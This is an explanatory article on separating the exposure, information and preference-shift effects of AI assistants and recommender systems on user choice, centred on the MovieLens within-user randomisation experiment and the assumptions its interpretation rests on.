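# Do AI assistants change what users believe, or only which options they see? Elicited beliefs as a test of influence on choice

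## Three ways an assistant can change a choice

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. People ask assistants what to buy, watch or do, and some take the advice. Suppose a student with £900 to spend asks an assistant which laptop to buy. The assistant names one model, the K, and the student buys it.

The assistant could have influenced that purchase in three ways. The student may never have heard of the K but would have picked it from any list that included it, so the assistant only had to list it. The student may have known of the K but thought its battery was poor, until the assistant said it lasts fourteen hours. Or the student may have known the K well and ruled it out because of its small screen, but cared less about films and more about a light bag after the conversation. The student may also have already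 settled on the K, in which case the assistant changed nothing.

An *option* is anything a user could choose, such as a laptop, a film, a savings plan or a course of action. *Exposure* means bringing an option to a user's notice without saying how good it is, and the *exposure effect* is the change in choice that exposure alone causes. The *information effect* is the change in choice caused by a change in the user's belief about how good the option is for them. A *preference shift* is a change in what the user wants, or in how they weigh an option's features, while their beliefs about the options stay the same.

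The receipt looks the same in every case. Economists have long faced this difficulty. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) pointed out that observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. A student who pays £200 extra for a sturdier laptop may expect it to last six years and care moderately about durability, or expect four years and care a great deal. Economists had usually dealt with this by assuming what people expect. Manski advised asking them and recording the answers as probabilities. When an assistant is involved, an outsider also cannot see which laptops the student considered.

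Survey results differ on how many people shop this way. KPRC AM 950's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026) cites a YouGov finding that 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, while Sataua's *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans had no plans to use it for holiday shopping. Traffic is still growing. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI sources rose 91% from the year before. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports over 100,000 advertisers on ChatGPT by October 2026. Qiu and Mei's *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) also lists ads in Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, and describes Claude as ad-free.

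### A model of the choice

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) sets out a model in which exposure and information enter at different points. The model is the groundwork for a field experiment on the film site MovieLens. Without its time subscripts, the model is as follows.

A person $i$ could in principle choose any option in a finite set $X$, such as every laptop on sale. But the person has only some of them in mind, because memory is limited, the others have never come up, or searching takes effort. The options the person has in mind form the *consideration set*, $\Gamma_i$. There is also an outside option, $o$, which for the student means keeping the old laptop.

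Each option has a *match value* for each person, $q_i(x)$: how good $x$ would turn out to be for $i$ in particular. A laptop that suits an essay writer may be hopeless for someone who edits video. Nobody knows the match value for certain before living with the thing, so the person holds a belief about it, with an average (the expected match value) and a spread (the uncertainty). A utility function $u_i$ turns match value into how strongly the person wants the option. The choice is then

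$$c_i \in \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \Gamma_i \cup \{o\}} \mathbb{E}[u_i(y)].$$

In words, the person looks at the options in mind, plus the outside option, and takes the one with the highest expected utility.

Exposure adds an option to $\Gamma_i$. A person cannot choose an option outside this set, however good it is. Once the option is in the set, the person may still prefer another, and often does. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) describes research in which consumers rejected about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggested.

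Information changes what the user believes about an option. Aridor and colleagues treat a recommendation as a noisy signal of match value. A person who takes the signal seriously moves towards the recommender's estimate and becomes more certain. The surer they were to begin with, the less they move. Suppose the student expects the K to be a 6 out of 10, the assistant's estimate is 8, and the student thinks such estimates are typically off by about 2 points (a standard deviation of 2). If the student's own uncertainty is also 2 points, the rational expectation is halfway between the two, at 7. If it is only 1 point, the weight on the assistant's estimate falls to $1^2/(1^2+2^2)$, or one fifth, and the expectation rises only to 6.4.

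A recommendation can also change a choice without changing the expected match value. The model assumes that utility is concave, so people dislike uncertainty and, between two laptops with the same expected match value, prefer the one they are surer about. If risk aversion $a$ is constant and the belief is normally distributed, a person ranks options by $\mu - \tfrac{a}{2}\sigma^2$, the expected match value minus a penalty for uncertainty. With $a$ at 0.5, a K with an expectation of 7 and an uncertainty of 2 scores $7 - 0.25 \times 4 = 6$, so the student chooses a familiar laptop that scores 6.5. If the assistant then points to long-term tests that halve the uncertainty but don't change the expectation, the K scores 6.75 and the student chooses it instead. An experimenter who asked only how good the student expected the K to be would see no effect on beliefs. *Belief elicitation*, the practice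 of asking people what they expect of an option before they choose, therefore has to include how sure they are.

Some of the information reaches the student indirectly. A recommendation makes it easy to open and read the specifications, and the student may learn more from them than from the assistant. This also counts as information in the model, because it affects the choice by changing what the student believes.

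A preference shift changes the utility function. Aridor and colleagues hold that function fixed, so this route is an addition to their model. Suppose the student scores laptops on lightness and screen, and utility is a weighted sum of the two scores. The K gets 9 for lightness and 5 for screen, while a rival, the R, gets 5 and 8. With a weight of 0.4 on lightness and 0.6 on screen, the K's utility is 6.6 and the R's is 6.8, so the student buys the R. After a conversation about carrying things around campus, the weights are reversed. The K's utility is now 7.4 and the R's is 6.2, so the student buys the K.

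The student's beliefs about both machines have not changed, but if asked how good the K would be overall, the student will now give a rating 0.8 points higher. An overall rating therefore cannot show whether the assistant gave the student information or changed the student's preferences. Questions about single features can distinguish the two better, provided the user can name the features that matter.

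Even then, it can be hard to tell a change in beliefs from a change in wants. In the model, people are unsure how much they will enjoy an option with given features. A student who remembers the walk to lectures and realises that a heavy bag will be a nuisance has learned something about match value. If a student never minded heavy bags but now wants to be seen with a thin laptop, what they want has changed. An assistant could cause either change with much the same sentence.

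### Two assistants with the same sales

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand students shop for a laptop with no assistant, a thousand use assistant A and a thousand use assistant B, and the three groups are otherwise alike. Assistant A shows a list of laptops that includes the K, without commenting on any of them. Assistant B never brings up the K unprompted, but praises it to students who ask about it.

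| | No assistant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who consider the K | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Their average expected match value for it, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of them who buy it | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Buyers | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Each assistant doubles the sales of the K, so a manufacturer with only the sales figures would call them equally effective. Under A, the extra hundred buyers think no better of the K than the original buyers did, but they had not known about it before. (The example generously assumes that students who hear of the K from A like it as much as those who found it alone. In a real market, the keenest buyers have often found the product already.) These students compared the K with the other options they had in mind and preferred it on their own view of its merits. If those views are roughly right, the assistant left them better off.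 A critic of A would have to check whether the list left out a better laptop or whether someone had paid for the K's place on it.

How we should judge B depends on whether 7.5 is accurate. If students who own a K end up rating it at 7.5, then students without an assistant were underrating it and B corrected a mistake. If owners rate it at 6.5, B's extra hundred buyers acted on a false expectation, and on average they passed over something that would have suited them better. A longer list would weaken A's effect but do little about B's, which would have to be remedied by correcting the praise.

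An assistant could also produce two hundred buyers by persuading students to care more about lightness, with the same four hundred considering the K. In that case the owners' ratings would not settle the matter, because the assistant would have changed the owners' standards.

Economists have built theories on both exposure and information. Aridor and colleagues describe one line of work in which recommendations force buyers to consider a product but tell them little else, and another in which recommendations inform buyers about how well a product suits them. Research on advertising is divided in the same way. Some studies of American banking and television advertising attribute the effect of ads to awareness, while other studies stress what buyers learn from ads.

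Public claims about assistants tend to assume one answer. OpenAI presents ads in ChatGPT as a help in discovering products, including ones people "might not have found otherwise", which is a claim about exposure. Advertisers' sales figures could not confirm it, since they would look the same if the ads had worked by raising people's opinion of products they already knew. The form of the message doesn't settle the question either. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence in AI answers into four tiers: product mentions, framing, redirection of what the user does next, and long-term shaping of preferences. Even a bare product mention, on the lowest tier, can bring the K to a student's mind, and a student who trusts the assistant may also take the mention as a sign of quality.

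### Random assignment and the control group

On Cyber Monday 2026, according to Adobe, visits to US retail sites from AI sources ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. Part of that gap probably reflects who chose to use AI rather than the advice they received. Someone who has described the laptop they want and clicked through to it was probably closer to buying than someone who tapped a link on social media. Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets the recommendation. The people who do not get it form the control group. The two groups are then alike on average in keenness to buy, budget, taste and everything else, including things nobody measured, and any chance imbalance tends to shrink as the groups grow. The control group shows what would have happened without the recommendation, so the difference in purchases between the groups estimates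 its average effect. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in the same way, as the change in a product's chance of being selected relative to a baseline with no intervention.

Researchers can also randomize products instead of people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly made a fifth of the titles in a large book catalogue "sponsored", then had participants choose a book from it. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time, so the researchers could measure each kind of promotion against that baseline.

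Comparison with a control group measures an assistant's total effect on choice, but not how much of it came from each of the three ways. In the laptop example, comparison with the students who had no assistant gives an effect of ten percentage points for A and ten for B. To split the total, an experimenter also needs an *exposure-only group*, whose members see the options without any recommendation, and a record of what users believed about the options before they chose.

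## The MovieLens field experiment

In 2021, Aridor and colleagues ran an experiment on MovieLens that both included an exposure-only group and recorded users' beliefs. MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website that has recommended films since 1997 and is maintained by GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota. Users rate films they have seen with up to five stars, and an algorithm uses all users' ratings to predict how many stars each user would give to films they have not seen.

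The top row of the home page displays eight "top picks", normally the eight unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. Each appears with its poster, title and predicted rating, and clicking on it opens a detail page with the trailer, synopsis, cast and similar films. In the experiment, recommending a film meant placing it among the top picks.

MovieLens neither sells nor streams films, so users have little reason to suspect that someone paid for a film's place in the top row. For the same reason, the researchers could not see what users watched and had to rely on users' own reports. One of the main results depends heavily on how they counted those reports.

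### Three sets of films for each user

The algorithm picks films that suit the user, who would probably have watched them more often than other films even without the recommendation. Comparing how often users watch recommended films and other films is therefore not enough to show the effect of recommending them. Researchers have often compared people who get personalised recommendations with people who get a list of popular items, but this comparison has the same flaw, because the personalised list contains better matches.

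Aridor and colleagues randomised films instead, separately for each user. This is *within-user randomisation*: different options get different treatments for the same person, so that each person is their own comparison. The researchers took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings among those the user had not seen, ranked them, and cut the ranking into 250 strata of three neighbours each. Chance then decided which film in each stratum went into which of three sets:

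- The control set. The researchers never asked the user about these films and kept them out of the top picks.
- The exposure-only set. The researchers asked the user about some of these films but kept all of them out of the top picks.
- The recommendation set. The researchers asked about some of these films too, and took all the top picks from this set.

Suppose a heist film, a war drama and a comedy rank 40th, 41st and 42nd for one user, with almost identical predicted ratings. The heist film might be assigned to the control set, the war drama to the exposure-only set and the comedy to the recommendation set, but any other arrangement is just as likely. Over 250 such draws, the three sets end up similar. The user may still hear of a control film from a friend or find it elsewhere on MovieLens, but that is equally likely for films in the other sets.

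The exposure-only set exists because asking people about a film brings it to mind. This is a nuisance in most surveys, but it was useful here because the researchers could ask about a film while revealing almost nothing about its quality. Users saw the title and poster but not the predicted rating, and they could not click through to the detail page. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the plan registered for the study, describes this exposure as a by-product of asking about beliefs.

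The difference in viewing between the control set and the exposure-only set estimates the effect of exposure. The difference between the exposure-only set and the recommendation set estimates the additional effect of a recommendation. Aridor and colleagues attribute this additional effect to information, assuming that a survey question about a film brings it to mind as effectively as listing it in the top picks.

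### What happened on each visit

The researchers surveyed users at most once a day, when they came to the site and before the home page appeared. Users first reported any films they had watched since their last visit, with a rating and an approximate date. They were then asked about ten films. For those they had already seen, they gave a rating and the approximate date of viewing. For those they had not seen, they predicted their rating on the site's usual scale and rated their certainty on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the certainty rating into an uncertainty score from 0 (most certain) to 1 (least certain), so each step on the five-point scale is worth 0.25. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) later discussed collecting such answers before people choose.

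A program selected the films for each visit as follows:

1. It removed any films the user had watched from the three sets.
2. It added a random number to the predicted rating of each remaining film and ranked the films in each set again.
3. It drew two films at random from the top eight of the exposure-only set and two from the top eight of the recommendation set.
4. It put these four films in the survey, together with the four it had drawn in the same way on the previous visit and two more from anywhere in the exposure-only set. On the first visit, when there was no previous draw, it took six films from anywhere in the exposure-only set.
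5. After the survey, it displayed the top eight films of the recommendation set as the top picks.

The random numbers in the second step had a standard deviation of about 0.45 stars. Without them, a user would have seen the same eight top picks on every visit until they watched one. Larger numbers would have varied the top picks more but made them suit the user less well. The researchers chose the size together with the people who run the site.

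Keeping two thirds of a user's best matches out of the top picks could also have made the recommendations noticeably worse. To check this, Aridor and colleagues compared users who joined with invited users who declined, before and after the study began. They found no sign that joining reduced the number of films people watched.

The films that return in the fourth step show how beliefs change. Suppose a user answers questions about four films on Monday. Two are from the recommendation set and appear among the top picks right afterwards, while the other two are from the exposure-only set and do not. On Friday the user answers the same questions again. The passage of time and the repeated questions should affect both pairs alike, so the difference between the pairs' changes in answers estimates the effect of the recommendation.

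### Who took part

The researchers invited 4,572 users, chosen at random from those who had rated more than 100 but fewer than 3,000 films and had rated films regularly in recent months. They invited 100 people on 29 March 2021, another 500 on 5 April and the remaining 3,972 on 15 April, and stopped collecting data on 31 October. Of those invited, 1,452 enrolled and 1,033 completed at least one survey about their beliefs. The main analysis covers the 1,006 of these who stayed in the study for at least a week, or 22% of those invited.

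The low take-up does not bias the comparison between sets, because every participant had films in all three. But the results describe only volunteers who had each rated over a hundred films and already used the site's recommendations. A newcomer probably knows of fewer films and has vaguer expectations of them, and could respond quite differently to both exposure and information.

The researchers planned for an average of 20 belief surveys per participant but got about four. They registered their plan on 11 May, six weeks after the first invitations, according to the registry entry for *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor 2021). They could in principle have looked at early answers before writing down their hypotheses, although most of the study was still to come.

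### How many more films users watched

Aridor and colleagues measured viewing in two ways. The ratings measure counted a film as watched during the study if the user rated it in that period. The stricter measure also required the user to have marked the film as unwatched beforehand or to have given a viewing date within the study.

They also compared the sets in two samples of films. The larger sample pairs each of the 1,006 users with all 750 films, giving 754,500 pairs. Most of these films never came up in a survey or among the top picks, which heavily dilutes any effect. The smaller sample contains only exposed strata (those in which at least one of the three films came up), about 31 per user.

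The researchers kept all three films from each exposed stratum, including any the user never encountered. Keeping only the films the user encountered would have lost the benefit of random assignment, because the program favoured films with higher predicted ratings.

The table gives the share of films in each set that users watched. The published results give the control rate and the successive gains from exposure and recommendation, and the other rates here are running sums of these. The last column is the gain from exposure divided by the total gain from both.

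| Sample and measure | Control | Exposure-only | Recommendation | Exposure's share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All films, ratings measure | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 33% |
| All films, stricter measure | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Exposed strata, ratings measure | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 46% |
| Exposed strata, stricter measure | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10% |

By the stricter measure, users watched 1.2% of control films, 1.4% of exposure-only films and 3.2% of films in the recommendation set. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation a further 1.8, so exposure accounts for 10% of the total increase. By the ratings measure, it accounts for 1.1 of 2.4 points, or 46%.

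The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 1.8 points as the gain over the control set. In the results table, 1.8 points is the gain over the exposure-only set. The paper's discussion of the table is consistent with this, since it puts the combined effect at over two points.

The two measures give nearly the same total effect but divide it differently, most likely because the ratings measure counts some old viewings as new. Suppose a user saw a film in 2015 and never rated it on MovieLens. If the film appeared in the survey, the user had to rate it, and the ratings measure counted that as a viewing in 2021. This could not happen with control films, because the researchers never asked about them.

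The differences fit this explanation. Over four surveys, a user would answer questions about 20 different exposure-only films but only eight from the recommendation set, assuming no film came up again except in the planned repeat. Old viewings should therefore inflate the exposure-only rate about two and a half times as much as the recommendation rate, and should not affect the control rate. In the exposed strata, the ratings measure is higher than the stricter one by 0.9 points for exposure-only films and 0.4 points for the recommendation set, and the two measures are equal for control films.

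Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Aridor and colleagues looked only at the films that the program drew for the survey from the top eight of each set, so users had answered questions about all of them. Users watched 1.5% of the exposure-only films and 2.7% of the recommended ones by the stricter measure, and 1.7% and 2.9% by the ratings measure. With both kinds of film surveyed equally, the gain from recommendation was 1.2 percentage points on both measures. This comparison includes no control films, so it cannot provide another estimate of exposure's share.

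The 10% figure is therefore more believable than the 46%, but it is imprecise. The standard error of the exposure effect is about 0.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from almost zero to about 0.4 points. When Aridor and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between users and between films, the gain from exposure was 0.4 points and the further gain from recommendation was 1.7, which raises exposure's share to 19%. The stricter measure may also favour exposure slightly, because users who have watched a film are more likely to report it when asked about it by name.

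The registered plan describes the survey of recent viewing but does not specify which of the two measures to use. Someone who preferred the ratings measure could report from the same experiment that exposure accounts for almost half of the effect.

### What happened to beliefs

If recommendations work by informing people, they should change what people expect of films, and those expectations should matter for what people watch. Expectations do appear to matter. Among exposure-only films, each additional star in a user's expected rating was associated with a 1.0 percentage point higher chance of watching the film, by the stricter measure. The chance was 2.3 points lower for the least certain answer than for the most certain. These are associations, since the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, but both are in the direction the model of choice predicts.

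The evidence that recommendations changed beliefs is weaker. In the registered plan, Aridor and colleagues predicted that a recommendation would make users more certain and bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. Across almost 9,000 repeated answers, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by an estimated 0.004 on average, on a scale where one step is 0.25. It reduced the distance between the user's expected rating and the site's prediction by an estimated 0.015 stars. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

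Aridor and colleagues did find effects among users who had been very uncertain about a film. Their estimates imply that, for a user who started at the least certain answer, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by 0.017 and brought the expected rating 0.055 stars closer to the prediction. For a user who started at the most certain answer, the estimates imply that uncertainty rose by 0.017 and the distance between the expected rating and the prediction grew by 0.046 stars, though the evidence for these increases is weak.

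The model implies that recommendations should affect uncertain users more. But the registered plan included a hypothesis about the average effect and none about a difference between certain and uncertain users. The effects are also very small. Even among the least certain users, uncertainty fell by about a fifteenth of one step on the answer scale.

By a rough calculation, such changes could explain only about 0.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that recommendation added to viewing in the same group of films. This assumes that the user started out as uncertain as possible, that the whole 0.055-star movement was upwards, and that beliefs affect viewing as strongly as the associations suggest. The higher expectation would then add $0.055 \times 1.0 \approx 0.06$ percentage points to the chance of watching the film, and the lower uncertainty would add $0.017 \times 2.3 \approx 0.04$.

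This does not rule out information as the main cause. Survey answers are imprecise, which tends to make the link between beliefs and viewing look weaker than it is. Aridor and colleagues also point out a gap in the data. Users who watch a film before the next survey can no longer say what they expect of it, so those whom a recommendation impressed most are the most likely to be missing from the second survey. Recommendation led to extra viewing for fewer than two films in a hundred. If it greatly improved users' opinions of those few films and did not change their opinions of the rest, those improved opinions could account for all the extra viewing while the average belief hardly moved.

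Still, the evidence for the information effect comes mostly from the viewing rates. Users watched more recommended films than exposure-only films, and the researchers attributed the difference to information. The belief answers are consistent with that explanation but add little support for it.

Another result fits it less well. Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations raised viewing more for films about which users already felt sure when first asked. These were also the films where recommendations changed beliefs least. For a film that a user expected to rate at 3.5 stars, the stricter estimates imply a gain of almost three percentage points if the user was as certain as possible, and less than half a point if they were as uncertain as possible.

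This has at least two possible explanations. People who are very unsure about a film may be so far from choosing it that a slightly better opinion of it makes no difference, while people who are nearly ready to watch it need only slight encouragement. Or people who are already confident that they will like a film may only need a reminder, which the top row provided. If the second explanation is right, some of the gain that Aridor and colleagues attribute to information would come from further exposure.

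All these figures come from the November 2022 version of the paper. The team revised it in December 2024 and renamed it *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) again conclude in the abstract of the latest version that information matters more than expanding the consideration set. They add that recommendations shape beliefs and viewing particularly among less experienced consumers, which also fits the model. But the study admitted only people with over a hundred ratings, so even its less experienced users were fairly experienced.

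### Detail pages and similar films

Recommendations also led users to look films up. Among the films drawn for the survey from the top eight of each set, users later visited the detail pages of about 1.2% of the exposure-only films and 5.7% of the recommended ones. Aridor and colleagues left out visits that users made after rating a film or shortly before, since users were probably not deciding whether to watch it then. Asking users about a film had no detectable effect on visits.

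Some of the rise may be due to convenience. Users could click on a top pick, but they had to search for an exposure-only film to learn more about it, because the posters in the survey weren't clickable. The rise still counts as an information effect if what users read changed their beliefs, and it probably did. Users who visited a film's page between two surveys ended up 0.055 lower on the uncertainty scale than non-visitors who had started at the same level, and their expected rating was about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction.

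These differences are much larger than the average effects of recommendation. However, users chose which pages to open, and someone who looks up a film may also have been reading about it elsewhere. The pages also cannot explain much of the average change in beliefs, because few users opened them. A recommendation raised the chance of a visit between surveys by only 2.4 percentage points.

Aridor and colleagues also tested whether a recommendation for one film taught users anything about similar films. If it did, recommending *John Wick* could change a user's beliefs about *The Equalizer*, which might be in the control set. This would be *interference*, where treating one option changes the outcome for another option of the same user. It would distort the comparison between the sets, because the control films would no longer be a baseline without recommendations.

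The researchers measured similarity using scores for how well each of 1,128 tags describes a film. By this measure, the three films closest to *John Wick* are two of its sequels and *The Equalizer*. Users held similar beliefs about similar films. They were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched, but not about films that resembled ones the site had recommended to them. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a link between certainty and recommendations as strong as the one with films they had watched, but not a weaker link.

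## What the comparison identifies and what it assumes

The MovieLens results rest on a simple sum. Let $Y_C$, $Y_E$ and $Y_R$ be the shares of films that users watched in the control, exposure-only and recommendation sets. The total effect of recommending films is then

$$Y_R - Y_C = (Y_E - Y_C) + (Y_R - Y_E).$$

The identity $Y_R - Y_C = (Y_E - Y_C) + (Y_R - Y_E)$ holds for any three numbers. Aridor and colleagues call $Y_E - Y_C$ the effect of exposure and $Y_R - Y_E$ the effect of information. Random assignment gives each difference a causal meaning, but it does not by itself justify these labels. The information label is the more doubtful one, because $Y_R - Y_E$ includes everything that a recommendation does and a survey question does not.

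Even a correct split of the assistant's effect depends on which change we count first. In the laptop example, 400 of a thousand students considered the K without an assistant, and a quarter of them bought it. If an assistant both lists the K and praises it, so that 800 students consider it and half of those buy it, buyers rise from 100 to 400. If we count the listing first, it adds 100 buyers and the praise adds 200. If we count the praise first, it adds 100 and the listing adds 200. Exposure therefore accounts for one third of the gain when counted first and two thirds when counted second, because praise wins more buyers when more people are considering the laptop.

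The MovieLens design always counts exposure first, so any gain that needs both exposure and information is credited to information. An exposure share of 10% means that exposure alone would have achieved a tenth of the total gain. Information alone might not have achieved the other nine tenths, since users cannot choose a film they don't have in mind.

### What the remainder contains

The remainder includes the effect of repetition as well as changed beliefs. An exposure-only film typically came up in one or two surveys, whereas a top pick stayed on the home page after the survey and could reappear on later visits. Someone choosing a film on Saturday may well remember the films the site displayed that day but not the ones in Monday's survey.

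The top picks were also easier to look into. Users could click through to a film's detail page or hover over the film to see its genres and the number and average of other users' ratings, while the survey allowed neither.

Some users may defer to the site. If a user thinks "this site knows my taste, so I'll probably like it", their belief has changed and the effect counts as information. But a user can also take the top pick just to finish choosing, without expecting to like it any more than before.

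The remainder may even include some widening of the consideration set. Aridor and colleagues assume that anyone exposed to a film considers it, but Honka, Hortaçsu and Vitorino (2017), in *Advertising, Consumer Awareness, and Choice*, treat knowing about an option and considering it as separate stages. A user might learn that a film exists from a poster in a survey, but might consider watching it only after seeing it in the top row.

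Finally, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) studied prominence in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, using the video-on-demand service of a large telecommunications company. Over half a year, they randomised the price of each suggested film and its slot on the television screen in more than 600,000 households. People in that country read from left to right, so films on the left get more attention. Viewers were less sensitive to the price of films in those slots, whichever films they were. In a simulation, a system that filled the slots to maximise the firm's profit left consumers with 8.4% less surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) than a system designed to maximise that surplus.

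Zhang and colleagues filled the slots at random, so a film's position was unrelated to its quality, but viewers did not know that. The effect of prominence was strongest at the start and weakened over time, and the researchers suggest that viewers learned to tell the good films from the bad ones in the prominent slots. If viewers at first took a prominent slot as a sign of quality, part of the effect came from a mistaken belief.

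Price sensitivity might help separate exposure from information. Zhang and colleagues cite a framework by Mitra and Lynch in which advertising makes buyers more sensitive to price if it brings more alternatives to mind, and less sensitive if it gives them reasons to prefer one product. Lower sensitivity would then suggest information rather than exposure. However, viewers who see a film on the left may not look along the rest of the row. They would then have fewer alternatives in mind, which would also lower their price sensitivity.

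### Four assumptions

To read $Y_E - Y_C$ as the exposure effect and $Y_R - Y_E$ as the information effect, one has to assume the following:

1. Exposure is the same in the exposure-only and recommendation groups.
2. There is no interference between one user's options.
3. Asking about an option does nothing except expose it.
4. The assigned treatment is the one delivered.

Assumption 1 probably fails on MovieLens, because the top picks were shown repeatedly and prominently. The bias is clearest among the films that the program drew for the survey from the top eight of each set. The recommended films in this group also appeared among the top picks, so they must have had more exposure than the films that were not recommended. The remainder therefore overstates the information effect in that comparison.

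The direction is less certain across the whole sets, because many top picks never came up in a survey. A user who must answer a question about a poster probably looks at it more closely than at one they can scroll past. If the survey exposed films more effectively than the top row did, the remainder understates the information effect.

Assumption 2 fails when choosing one option rules out another. Suppose a user will watch exactly one film and is equally drawn to the heist film (control), the war drama (exposure-only) and the comedy (recommendation set), so each has a one in three chance. The site then recommends the comedy. Its chance rises to 50%, and the chances of the other two fall to 25% each. The comedy is now 25 percentage points ahead of the heist film, but the recommendation raised its own chance by only 17 points. The other 8 points come from the drop in the heist film's chance,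 so the comparison overstates the effect by half.

In this example, all of the bias goes into the remainder, because the war drama and the heist film lose equally and the difference between them stays at zero. If exposure had made the user more likely to consider the war drama, that film would have lost more to the recommendation than the heist film. The comparison would then understate the exposure effect as well as overstate the information effect.

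On MovieLens the distortion is probably modest, because users had hundreds of alternatives, including films outside the experiment, and could watch an extra film instead of giving one up. In an extreme case, users would have watched the same number of their 750 films without any treatment. The viewing rate without treatment would then have been about 1.0% in all three sets, and the recommendation set's true gain across all films would be about 0.6 points instead of 0.9.

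The problem is worse where people book or buy one thing at a time. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) studies online marketplaces, where booking one listing usually means not booking the others in the same search results. Randomising listings then systematically overstates the effect of a treatment, most of all near the top of the page, where listings compete for most of the attention. One remedy is to give groups of similar listings the same treatment, but this fails if the researcher groups them wrongly. The paper instead proposes reordering the results so that some searches show mainly treated listings at the top and others mainly untreated ones, then comparing whole searches rather than individual listings.

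Interference can also make the comparison understate the effect. This would happen if good opinion spilled over to similar control films, though Aridor and colleagues did not detect such a spillover. Both directions of interference occur in shops, according to two earlier studies summarised in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023). Kumar and Hosanagar found that a link from one product's page to a substitute raised the substitute's sales by 24.5%, while the first product's sales per page view fell by 8.5%. Kumar and Tan found that displaying products that go together, such as clothes and accessories, jointly increased the sales of both.

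Assumption 3 is doubtful too. To predict a rating, a user has to imagine watching the film, which a glance at a poster doesn't require. The user may also guess that the site asks about films it expects them to like, and so take the question as a sign of quality. Either way, $Y_E - Y_C$ would probably overstate the exposure effect.

If the researchers ask about both kinds of film equally often, the effect of the question cancels out of the remainder, unless the question changes how users respond to the recommendation. For example, someone who has just predicted two stars for a film may stick to that opinion when the film appears among the top picks. The remainder would then understate a recommendation's effect on people who have not answered a survey.

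The MovieLens data would allow a partial check. If users later watched the two top picks drawn for each survey more often than the other six, then asking about a movie affected viewing beyond the effect of displaying it.

Assumption 4 fails because a user who made four visits saw at most 32 of the 250 films in the recommendation set among the top picks. Looking only at exposed strata reduces the resulting dilution but does not remove it. With some 20 exposure-only films surveyed and about 31 exposed strata per user, the exposure-only film never appeared in roughly a third of those strata, which pulls the estimated exposure effect towards zero. A similar dilution affects the recommended films, so the net bias in exposure's share depends on how many different top picks the user saw.

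Researchers can correct for this if they know what share of the assigned films appeared. If one in ten appeared and the average gain across all assigned films was 0.2 percentage points, the films that appeared gained 2 points on average, provided that assignment had no effect on the films that did not appear.

Control films can also receive some of the treatment, for instance in the home page's rows of recent releases and favourites from the past year. This favours none of the three sets, but it shrinks the exposure effect in particular, because another reminder adds little when a user already has the film in mind. The small exposure effect on MovieLens may partly reflect how many films its users already knew.

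### Whether the changed belief caused the choice

Asking users what they believe does not by itself show that a recommendation changed their choices by changing their beliefs, because it can affect the two separately. This is true even if the recommendation raises what users expect of a film and users tend to watch films they expect more of. Suppose that ten out of a hundred users already expect to love a film but have forgotten about it. Seeing it in the top row reminds them, and they watch it. Another fifty raise their expected rating by half a star but have no free evening to watch it. The average expected rating rises by a quarter of a star and viewing rises by ten percentage points, but nobody watched the film because of a changed belief.

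In statistics, a step through which a treatment may affect an outcome is a *mediator*. Let $Y(r,b)$ be a user's choice given treatment $r$ and belief $b$, where $r$ is 1 for a recommendation and 0 for exposure alone. Let $B_1$ and $B_0$ be the beliefs the user would hold in those two cases. The effect of the recommendation is then

$$Y(1,B_1) - Y(0,B_0) = [Y(1,B_1) - Y(1,B_0)] + [Y(1,B_0) - Y(0,B_0)].$$

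The part of the recommendation's effect on choice that comes from changing the user's belief is $Y(1,B_1) - Y(1,B_0)$. To calculate it, we need $Y(1,B_0)$, the choice the user would make if they received the recommendation but kept the belief they would have had without it. We can't observe that choice when the recommendation changes the belief.

Researchers can estimate the effect of beliefs on choice only by comparing people who received the same treatment but hold different beliefs. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) sets out an assumption, sequential ignorability, that makes such an estimate valid. The first part of the assumption is that treatment is as good as random, which random assignment ensures. The second is that beliefs are also as good as random among people with the same treatment and the same measured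 background, which means that nothing unmeasured may influence both what they believe and what they choose.

Randomly assigning the recommendation does not rule out other causes that affect both a user's expectations and their choice. A friend who is enthusiastic about a film may raise a user's expectations and also invite them to watch it together. Recording more about users in advance would not be enough either, because the recommendation can itself create such a cause. It may lead a user to watch the trailer, which raises their expectations and also puts them in the mood for a heist film that evening. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend calculating how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to reduce the mediated effect to zero.

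Aridor and colleagues take it as self-evident that beliefs influence what people watch, and few would dispute that people tend to watch what they expect to enjoy. But estimating what share of the effect occurred through beliefs requires knowing the size of that influence, and the MovieLens data show only the size of the association between beliefs and viewing.

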